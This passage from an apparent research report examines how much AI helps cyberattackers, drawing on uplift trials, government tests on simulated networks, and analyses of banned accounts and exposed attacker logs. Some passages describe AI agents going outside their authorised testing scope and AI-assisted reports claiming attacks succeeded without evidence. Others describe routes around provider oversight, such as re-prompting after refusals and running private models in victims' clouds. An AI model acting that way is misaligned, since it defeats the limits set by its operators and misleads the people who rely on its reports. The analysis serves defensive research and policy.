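Some of these uses are rather ordinary. One sample of the disguised Russian malware checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently as filler. The Japanese case is the most similar to GTG-1002 because the agents chose their own tools and recorded what they found, but Google describes a search for weaknesses rather than a theft of secrets.

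Otto reports that in November Google was still describing a China-linked group as building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Microsoft (2026) likewise says in its *Digital Defense Report* on the year to June that agents are "beginning" to automate more of an attack. Evidence from outside Anthropic therefore supports the view that several states use AI for parts of their operations. Public evidence of a state campaign in which AI ran most of each intrusion still comes largely from Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

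### Why the most capable services may be the least visible

Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so state operators that run private models don't appear in its records. Those that use commercial models can split the work among several companies, so each sees only part of it.

Google suspects UNC6508 of installing open-weight AI models in its victims' cloud systems, SiliconANGLE reports. No commercial AI provider could then read the group's requests, and the victims would pay for the computing power. Detection would depend more on the victim's security controls, as eSecurity Planet points out, and a research institute may have nobody watching for an unexpected AI model.

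The uses of AI that most help a careful intelligence service may also leave the fewest traces. Otto reports that the fully automated tools Google found gained speed at the expense of stealth. That tradeoff is acceptable to a thief with 1,000 targets, but not to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for a year. The spy can instead use AI to study software in a laboratory before the intrusion and to read the stolen files afterwards. The victim can't see either use, and neither can an AI provider if the model is private.

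An invented example shows how much this could distort the public record. Suppose 1,000 criminal operations and 20 top-level state operations use AI in a year. If 80% of the criminal operations use commercial models and providers catch half of those, they find 400 cases. If 20% of the state operations use commercial models and providers catch a quarter of those, they find one. The providers' records would then show 400 criminal operations for every state operation, when the actual ratio is 50 to 1.

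Even the cases that providers find become public only if the providers choose to publish them. Martin notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall figures for misuse. David Agranovich, a former US national security official who now works at Google, points out that people know about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He fears that companies will stop sharing such findings unless governments reward or require it.

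Midnight Blizzard, one of the better-known state groups, is a counterexample because it used Claude despite the risk of exposure. Perhaps it considered the best closed models worth that risk, or regarded its accounts as disposable. It may also have kept more sensitive work elsewhere. Anthropic's records of the group show that skilled services do use commercial models, but not how much of their work involves them.

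The published cases come from American companies and mostly describe espionage by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. American and allied intelligence services presumably use AI too, but they can do so with a provider's permission or on their own systems, so their work would not appear in a report on misuse.

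## Experiments on how much AI helps novices and experts

To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers run experiments in which volunteers attack practice systems, some with AI and some without. Records of real attacks are a poor way to measure this because nobody can rerun an attack without AI.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people, group them by skill and randomly choose who in each group may use AI. Everyone then attempts the same tasks on identical systems, with the same time limit. The uplift is the success rate of the people with AI minus that of the people without it.

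Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. In a 2026 contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, 17 of the 25 highest-placed teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Anyone who simply compared teams with and without agents would credit the agents with skill that the teams already had. Such a comparison can also understate AI's benefit. SecurityBrief UK reports that, in Hack The Box's figures, low-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often got trapped in unproductive loops, but some of them may have used AI because they were already struggling.

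A trial also needs enough people. Suppose 20 of 40 novices finish a task with AI and 13 of 40 finish it without. The uplift is 50% − 32.5% = 17.5 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the result) runs from about −4 to 39 points, so the AI may have made no difference or even slightly lowered the success rate. The researchers would need about 120 novices in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gain of this size.

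Recruiting and testing that many people can take months, and the models may improve a lot in that time. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials. The remedies they describe include standard task libraries and test systems with tracked versions.

### Why a model's own score is not uplift

In most tests of AI hacking ability, a model works on a task alone and passes or fails. This is much cheaper than a trial with human participants, but the score doesn't measure what a user could have done without the model or how well they would have used it.

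Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems alone. An expert who already solves 90% has little to gain except time. A novice who solves 5% might reach 60% by giving the model every problem, or only 20% if they ask the wrong questions and misunderstand the answers. The same model could therefore raise a person's score by almost nothing, 15 points or 55 points, depending on who uses it and how.

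People sometimes limit what a capable model achieves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new problems. The participants had an AI assistant, but their unclear instructions and missing context often held them back more than the models' reasoning did. Agents working alone avoided this problem, and the best one scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost about $96 to run. The study had no comparable group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but the agents' scores would probably overestimate how much the assistant helped most participants.

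Skill with AI also mattered, independently of hacking skill. Tang and colleagues found that participants who knew little about security but had used AI a lot could get competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few problems.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found an even wider gap between models' scores and people's results. Models do well on written biology tests, but in this trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial is only loosely comparable to hacking, because a chatbot can't do laboratory work for a novice, whereas an agent can use a computer.

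### RAND's trial with models from 2025

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, half of them with access to AI. Some were novices, and others had technical experience, in some cases in cybersecurity. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked problems that made up a whole attack. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

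Most estimates of how much AI helped people complete a whole chain were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of 157 people split by skill and access to AI can easily fail to confirm one, as the invented example shows.

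Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. This is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not enable novices to complete a difficult attack in the time available. But the completion rate doesn't measure smaller gains. A novice who got halfway through a chain with AI, instead of a tenth of the way without it, would still count as having failed.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Against real targets, this might mean that more people attempt attacks but not many more complete them. The threat could still become serious if those people kept trying or later got a better model.

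Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make the AI group look slower, and the true gain in speed might be larger than measured.

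Safeguards led the AI to refuse at least one request from half of the participants who had it. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests, which is about a fifth of everyone with AI, or roughly 16 people. The participants were volunteers in a legitimate study, so they risked nothing by asking again, whereas a real attacker with a subscription might lose the account.

### Progress short of a complete attack

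Counting the steps completed in a task can reveal help from AI that a completion rate misses. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used this method to study "script kiddies", the security industry's name for opportunistic attackers with little skill of their own. The study used eight small tasks covering five ATT&CK tactics, and experts checked that each step was feasible. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet.

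Participants with the AI's code got 0.88 steps further on average than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The whole interval is above zero, so the AI probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants with the code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which compared the effect sizes of the eight tasks, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen attempt with AI code would go further than one without. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% that would mean no difference, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the small number of tasks. Both analyses found an effect in the same direction, but neither can predict well what would happen on a new task.

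Weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. RAND also saw larger gains for novices, so the pattern is plausible. But people who do badly once often do better the next time anyway, because their first result was partly bad luck, which could account for some of the 47%.

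### RAND's follow-up with agents

In June 2026, RAND reported that its researchers had given the challenges from the human trial to an agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a program froze. People in the earlier trial had mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours with chatbots.

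The models were newer, and they were now running as agents. A chatbot's user has to carry out each suggestion, read the result and describe what went wrong, and a novice can make a mistake at any step. An agent does all of this itself. RAND's comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing the person, though Tang and colleagues' contest suggests that removing the person can help a lot.

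RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is probably right, but RAND inferred it from what the agent did, as no novices took part in the follow-up. The researchers who ran the agent could recognise a frozen program and knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice might give up during installation, choose the wrong target or stop when the agent appeared to be stuck.

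A rough formula shows how much this omission matters. Let a be the share of novices who could install an agent and keep it running, s its success rate once running and b the share of novices who would succeed without AI. Then

uplift = a × s − b

For the harder challenges, b was close to zero in the human trial, and the follow-up suggests that s is close to one, so the uplift would be about a. If only half of novices could manage the agent, the uplift would be about 50 points, far more than the 18 points on the easiest chain in the earlier trial. An agent's solo score is therefore more informative about uplift for people who could do almost nothing without it than for experts, whose b may already be high. However, the experiment did not measure a, and a will change as agents become easier to install.

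In the follow-up, RAND saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. This makes the run less useful as a measure of what the later model could do alone. It also suggests that an organisation that only partly cleans up after one intruder could make the next agent's work cheaper.

### Experienced testers with and without AI

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a trial with 40 people who had experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers matched participants into 20 pairs by experience, then chose at random which member of each pair could use AI. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network. They could reach some machines from outside the network, but had to break in further to reach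 the internal ones.

The testers with AI used a commercial coding agent running a DeepSeek model. The researchers wanted a set-up that would seldom refuse authorised work, so the trial can't show how much safeguards would have reduced the uplift. They also ran the agent once on its own. Experts checked the evidence for each reported weakness and scored its severity from one to eight points.

| Measure | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Agent alone |
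|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 | One run only |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | None |
| Any action outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both more valid findings and a higher score. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than either novice study produced. The AI also added little cost, roughly $7.50 per participant, or about 5% of what participants were paid.

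A tester working without AI got the highest score. Testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI reported, one of them critical. A very good tester can therefore still beat most people with an agent, at least an agent of this strength. The trial can't show whether the top scorer would have done better with AI. Only three people in each group were in the most experienced category, too few to estimate uplift for top experts separately.

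#### What the people added

Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average tester using AI but never got a foothold inside the network. It kept working on one outward-facing system, where it made many findings but found no way further in. A tester who hit the same obstacle told the agent to try another system, and the agent reached the internal machines from there.

The testers intervened 1,131 times in total, about once every eight or nine minutes per tester. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester asked it to search more widely, and the agent eventually got inside. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. This kind of judgement is part of what a skilled operator contributes, and a novice who trusted the agent's assessment would probably have stopped too.

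Using the same AI also made the testers attack in more similar ways. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same system. Two of the testers without AI used a different route, which no one with AI managed to exploit. Fixing the common entry point would have blocked the route those 12 took, though some of them might have found another, and it would not have stopped the two who used the different route.

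Testers with AI submitted 411 candidate findings, compared with 139 from testers without it, which created more work for the reviewers. The reviewers rejected 25.5% of the AI-assisted findings. The rejection rate without AI works out at about 19%, so the larger number of findings was a bigger problem than the drop in quality. Some AI-assisted reports claimed a successful attack without evidence or attributed a weakness to the wrong machine.

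#### Why more actions went out of bounds

Every tester had a written list of permitted targets. Four of the testers with AI accounted for 87% of the out-of-scope actions in their group. Even with those four and their partners excluded, 11 of the remaining 16 testers with AI went out of scope, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

In one case, a tester asked the agent to check two permitted networks, and the agent also found and tested a third. In another, the agent suggested an out-of-scope network and the tester selected it. The agent then treated that selection as permission, even after finding that the network was not on the original list.

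Yu and colleagues conclude that technical controls should enforce an agent's limits, because written instructions and a person watching are not enough. This supports the earlier advice to give agents narrow access, since even trained testers could not reliably keep their agents within bounds. A criminal has no authorised scope to exceed and may welcome the extra targets, but a spy who wants to stay hidden may not want them.

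The trial covered one network and one model, and it included no novices. Its participants were closer to lone operators than to ordinary users. The finding that an agent needs a person to get inside a network may also depend on the model, because stronger models have since completed long attacks by themselves in AISI's tests.

### AISI's results on simulated networks

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two of AISI's simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used produced roughly the same extra progress, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An actor who can pay for more computing power can therefore get further with the same model, though each further gain of that size costs about ten times as much.

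AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate would nearly triple the time horizon in a year, and the second would multiply it almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They succeeded on almost all of the longest tasks, so AISI no longer had tasks hard enough to measure the two models well.

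This pace helps explain why the human trials become outdated so quickly. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the results came out in May 2026. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have nearly quadrupled in those nine months.

The simulated networks have not stayed difficult for AI models for long either. The table gives AISI's results for three of them, the most recent of which are from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

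| Simulated network | Reported | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company, 32 steps | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system, 7 steps | Spring 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a company with stronger defences | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
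| | | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The version of a model can also matter. AISI notes that its spring results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it had tested before, and that this version was the first to complete Cooling Tower.

Zero Energy was a harder test because AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur OC1 operation would pay for nearly six median runs. The models also formed and tested hypotheses and built their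 own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

An amateur could not get this result just by paying for access to the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The network was also easier to attack in some ways than a well-defended company's. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI responded to the intrusion. Some security features were off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike those of most organisations, but these differences don't always make a network easier to attack.

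AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Yu and colleagues' testers did get their agent further by steering it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without steering. If an agent can always defeat a network alone, a novice and an expert with the same access should get much the same result. The expert would then have an advantage on harder targets, especially those where someone is watching and responds.

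## What records of real misuse show about skill and risk

Experiments show what volunteers can do to practice systems in a few hours, but real attackers choose their own targets and take as long as they like, so records of their activity help show whether skill still matters. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Anthropic found that the technical skill of people it had banned was only weakly related to how much risk their use of AI posed. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, read logs that attackers left behind and concluded that skill largely determined what the attackers achieved.

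### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company banned more accounts than this, but only these had enough detail to analyse. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations.

For each account, the researchers summarized what the person had done with Claude and matched each technique in the summary to an entry in ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 of them.

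Most people wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to write malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after breaking in. These figures count what people asked Claude to do, which may be only part of what they did. Someone who had Claude write malware and then moved through the victim's network by hand would be counted only as writing malware.

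The techniques were mostly familiar. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, analyzes 793 accounts from an earlier version of the same data and counts how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by at most one known program.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding points for three things.

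| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear bad intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Model's contribution | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, with extra weight for tools that let it act automatically |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers (automated detectors) and investigators |

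Anthropic's method adds the points because multiplying them would give zero to the accidental inventor described earlier, who meant no harm. That person would score 0 + 31.5 + 27 = 58.5, with no points for threat and 90% of the points for each of the other two parts. The average for the banned accounts was 46.8, so an innocent person could outscore most of the people Anthropic banned for malicious activity.

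That is acceptable because the score only ranks cases for attention, though it would be absurd in a measure of guilt. Addition also helps in the opposite case, where someone with obvious bad intent has built working malware but has no known victim. Guru and colleagues want to notice that person before the malware is used, but multiplication would give a score of zero until there was some sign of impact.

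However, the total doesn't show how much each of the three parts contributed. A thief with middling marks on all three could also score 58.5, but the right response would be quite different.

### Skill, technique counts and hands-on work

Threat points are partly based on technical skill, so comparing skill with the full score would be circular. Guru and colleagues instead compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.08, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

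They also report that dropping skill from the score left the six riskiest accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the others. This is limited evidence about how much skill matters, because skill is one of several ingredients in a part of the score worth 35 points. Removing a small piece of a total rarely changes the order much, even if that piece is important in the real world.

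The correlation of 0.28 may also be too low, because Claude graded each person's skill from their instructions and use of tools. An expert who types a lazy instruction can look like a beginner, especially when the agent does the rest. If half of the variation in the grades were random error, a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.28. Even 0.40 would leave most of the variation unexplained, so the finding would still hold, but less strongly.

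The number of techniques was no better as a guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. It also varied little with skill. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran most of its campaign through agents, scored the full 100 for risk with 30 techniques. Several accounts in the lowest risk category used more techniques than that, but GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffolding.

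Hands-on work inside a victim's network was by far the best marker of a risky account. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4 points, nearly 10 above the overall mean. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because a person already inside a network usually has a victim, which should raise the points for impact. It is still a practical sign for providers to look for, since it identifies people who have gone beyond preparing an attack.

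### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work without having to become more skilled.

They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and nearly 1.3 in the second. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole rise. That would be a large improvement for half a year, but not impossible, because the company was learning what to look for.

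Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and use for phishing (deceptive messages) fell by 8.6%. This may be because attackers moved on to later stages of an intrusion, or because Anthropic got better at noticing those stages. Running the same detectors on data from both halves of the year would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The rise was also mostly from low to medium risk. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data were rated high or critical risk, which is at most seven accounts.

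Verizon's breach records offer only a partial check on whether this did more damage, because they end in October 2025, early in the study's second half. The evidence up to then is mixed. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of real breaches was 16%, the same as the year before. Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of those techniques, and its share of breaches rose from 20% to 31%. AI may have contributed to that increase, but breach records seldom show whether the attacker used it.

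### What Talos found in attackers' logs

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep records on the computer where they run. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that attackers had accidentally exposed theirs online (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*). Talos published its study of these records in August 2026, and for several operators it assessed different skills separately.

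| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool, followed by long arguments with the model over changes |
| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced at email, novice to intermediate at software | A large platform that ran, with serious faults |
| French-speaking thief of passwords and keys | Intermediate at running an intrusion, novice to intermediate at software | Data from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
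| Brazilian Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate at security, weaker at software | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, none of them right |

The builder of the flooding tool is closest to an ordinary user. This person knew what they wanted but did not understand how the program worked and could not fix it without the model's help. They already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, so their means of attack did not come only from programming skill. Other novices, hoping to earn rewards for reporting software flaws, told the model to find something critical without saying where to look, and became frustrated when it found little.

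Hephaestus, at the other end, was a private toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks. It could take an operation from the first research on a victim to lasting access without human action. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos also found an apparently legitimate researcher who got more than 40 documented findings after giving the model precise limits and a list of what each kind of flaw was worth.

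Talos concludes from such cases that unskilled people can use AI to produce malicious tools that work to some extent but cannot improve them, while AI greatly increases what experts can do. The bulk-email operator is the most instructive case because their skills were uneven. They noticed when delivery figures looked too good to be true and made the AI investigate its earlier work. But they seldom reviewed the code, and a fault in how the system signed its messages lasted for the whole recorded period, until Gmail began to limit the mail.

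Talos's evidence also has a circularity problem. In the French-speaking thief's case, its researchers recovered no conversation, so they judged the person's skill from instruction files, tools and output. Judging skill by the quality of someone's tools makes it likely that the people judged skilled will have good tools. Talos's case studies can show that skill made a difference for particular people, but not how large the difference is across attackers in general.

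### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sources measure different things. Guru and colleagues score how concerning a person's use of AI is, whether or not an attack succeeds, while Talos judges what people managed to build and do.

The password-guessing attack shows how far apart these can be. The agent wrote the tool, ran it against a website and monitored its progress, which is a lot of help with a potentially harmful act. It would probably earn many points for the model's contribution. As an attack it achieved nothing. (Some of this tester's work may have been authorised, which would lower the points for threat.)

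Both findings could also be true of the same group of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge scores attacks out of 100. A novice who would score 5 alone scores 40 with AI, and an expert who would score 60 alone scores 90. AI adds 35 points for the novice and 30 for the expert, so its contribution hardly depends on skill, but the expert still scores more than twice as high. The controlled trials also tended to find larger gains for novices, but did not find that novices caught up with experts.

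Researchers still disagree about what makes an attacker dangerous. Guru and colleagues write that orchestration, meaning the way a person arranges agents to carry out a whole operation, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. Hephaestus is an example of such orchestration, and Talos treats it as the work of capable people. Designing such a system takes skill, though not the same skill as writing an exploit by hand. On this reading, Anthropic has found that an old kind of expertise predicts risk less well than it did, while Talos has found that some kind of expertise still matters a great deal.

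Free attack frameworks complicate this, because attackers can download the orchestration ready-made, as the Cairn attacker did. If that becomes normal, the ability to build scaffolding will also distinguish attackers less, and the ability to choose targets and use the results will distinguish them more.

#### Evidence from ordinary coding work

A much larger set of records suggests how much knowledge a person needs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could rate highly if they knew exactly what an accounting script had to do. A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to reach their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

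| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, so the gap does not come only from experts choosing easier jobs. Most of the benefit came from getting beyond novice level, and deep expertise added a little more. A software background mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

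This supports Talos's view that the user's knowledge affects the result, but it also suggests that a criminal may need only a working knowledge of the subject. For an attacker, the subject might be how company networks fit together or what buyers will pay for. Programming could matter less than either, which is consistent with the case of the bulk-email operator.

However, most of the work in these sessions differs from breaking into a defended network, and nobody in an ordinary session is trying to stop the user. Deep expertise may matter more against an opponent. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users who expressed themselves clearly might be rated higher on both.

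### What each company could see

Anthropic's 832 accounts include only people who used Claude, were caught by the company and left enough detail to study. This selection could make skill and harm look less closely related than they are among attackers as a whole. If accounts tend to attract attention because the user is visibly expert or the activity is visibly harmful, unskilled people doing minor things would be missing from the data. The link would look weaker still if the most skilled and harmful people escape detection.

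Talos could see work done with several companies' models, and sometimes with models that had no safeguards. It could also see tools and stolen files that a model provider might never receive. But it depended on people leaving their records exposed, and careless people may be less skilled in other ways too. An expert who runs a private model and cleans up afterwards would be missing from both studies.

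Even with an attacker's logs, investigators cannot always tell what AI contributed. Talos found a Turkish-speaking operator who ran hidden cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines, with up to 582 connected at once. The operator used AI constantly to manage servers, but the recovered conversations contained no evidence that AI helped create the mining tools, so counting the whole operation as AI uplift would be a guess.

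These limits make the correlation of 0.28 a poor estimate for attackers in general. They matter less for the narrower claim that a provider can't safely ignore an account just because its owner seems unskilled.

### Sophistication as a clue to identity

Investigators have often taken a polished attack as a sign of a well-funded team. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart. Townsend (2026) reports a similar view from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

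VoidLink, a set of malicious tools for attacking Linux and cloud systems, shows how malware can wrongly appear to be the work of a well-resourced organisation. Techzine reports that its internal documents described three teams working to a schedule of 16 to 30 weeks. Researchers at the security company Check Point at first took this as a sign of a well-resourced organisation. Then they noticed that the software was growing much faster than the schedule allowed. They found that an AI model had generated the plan, and that one person had probably gone from an idea to working software in less than a week.

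Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) attributes the discovery to a security mistake that exposed how the developer had worked, rather than to analysis of the malware. The developer appears to have been technically skilled, so VoidLink is not evidence that a novice could have done the same. The quality of the software was a fair indication of the developer's ability but a very poor guide to the size of the organisation.

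A small share of lone operators could mislead investigators if AI made their attacks look professional. Suppose lone operators carry out 100 break-ins and states carry out 10. If 4% of the lone operators' attacks and 80% of the states' attacks look professional, that is four by individuals and eight by states, so a state is the better guess for a professional-looking attack. If AI raises the lone operators' share to 16%, there are 16 by individuals and still eight by states, so an individual becomes the better guess, even though most lone operators still do clumsy work.

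How far this has already happened is uncertain. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. The small number of high-risk accounts in Verizon's data suggests that attacks resembling a state's work remain rare among the people Anthropic catches. A sophisticated attack is probably still some evidence that a state was responsible, but weaker evidence than it used to be. A crude attack was never good evidence that a state wasn't involved.

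Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes the types of actor better than sophistication does. It attributed GTG-20006 to Russian espionage based on an operator's language and online alias, the choice of victims, the group's methods and a match with public reporting. Talos inferred from private working notes, with medium confidence, that the thief of passwords and keys spoke French. In another case, Talos cautioned that language alone cannot establish someone's nationality or location.

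A victim can usually see only what happened on its own systems and seldom has access to the attacker's notes or instructions, so it may learn the attacker's intent late or never. If an intruder at the invented hospital opened only the foreign minister's file, the staff would have good reason to suspect a spy. If the intruder copied every patient's record, it could be a gang planning extortion, or an intelligence service that wanted one file and took the rest as cover. The hospital might have to wait for a ransom demand to find out, and if none came, that would be only weak evidence of a spy.

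Investigators therefore depend more on AI providers' records and on mistakes like those that exposed the OALABS attacker and VoidLink's developer. If a lone operator avoids such mistakes and uses a private model, the victim may not be able to tell whether the attacker was one person or a state team.

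## Estimating risk by actor and setting capability thresholds

To compare the danger from different actors, analysts need to estimate how much harm each type does in a year. The usual method multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attacks per actor × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years. "Loss" means the victim's loss, which can be quite different from the attacker's earnings. For example, JadePuffer's operator may have earned nothing from the records the victim lost. The formula forecasts harm, unlike Anthropic's additive score, which ranks accounts for attention.

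AI can change all four quantities. It can bring in more attackers and let each of them attack more often. The chance of success may rise because an agent writes better code or keeps trying for longer, or fall because defenders use AI too. The average loss could rise if a gang can now break into a large company, or fall if attacks take so little effort that thousands of small shops become worth robbing.

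The quantities also affect one another. If many beginners start attacking, the average success rate may drop even though AI has made every attacker better.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Low-skilled actors without AI | Low-skilled actors with AI | States without AI | States with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks per actor | 10 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
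| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 30% | 36% |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 4,000 | 6 | 14.4 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $200 million | $120 million | $288 million |

AI multiplies the harm from low-skilled actors by 20 and the harm from states by only 2.4, but states still do more harm in total. Which actor appears most worrying therefore depends on whether actors are ranked by uplift or by total harm.

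A company deciding whether to release a model would probably care most about the added harm, which is $190 million from low-skilled actors and $168 million from states. These figures are close enough that changing one guess can reverse their order. If AI did not improve the low-skilled actors' success rate, their total would be $100 million and their added harm $90 million.

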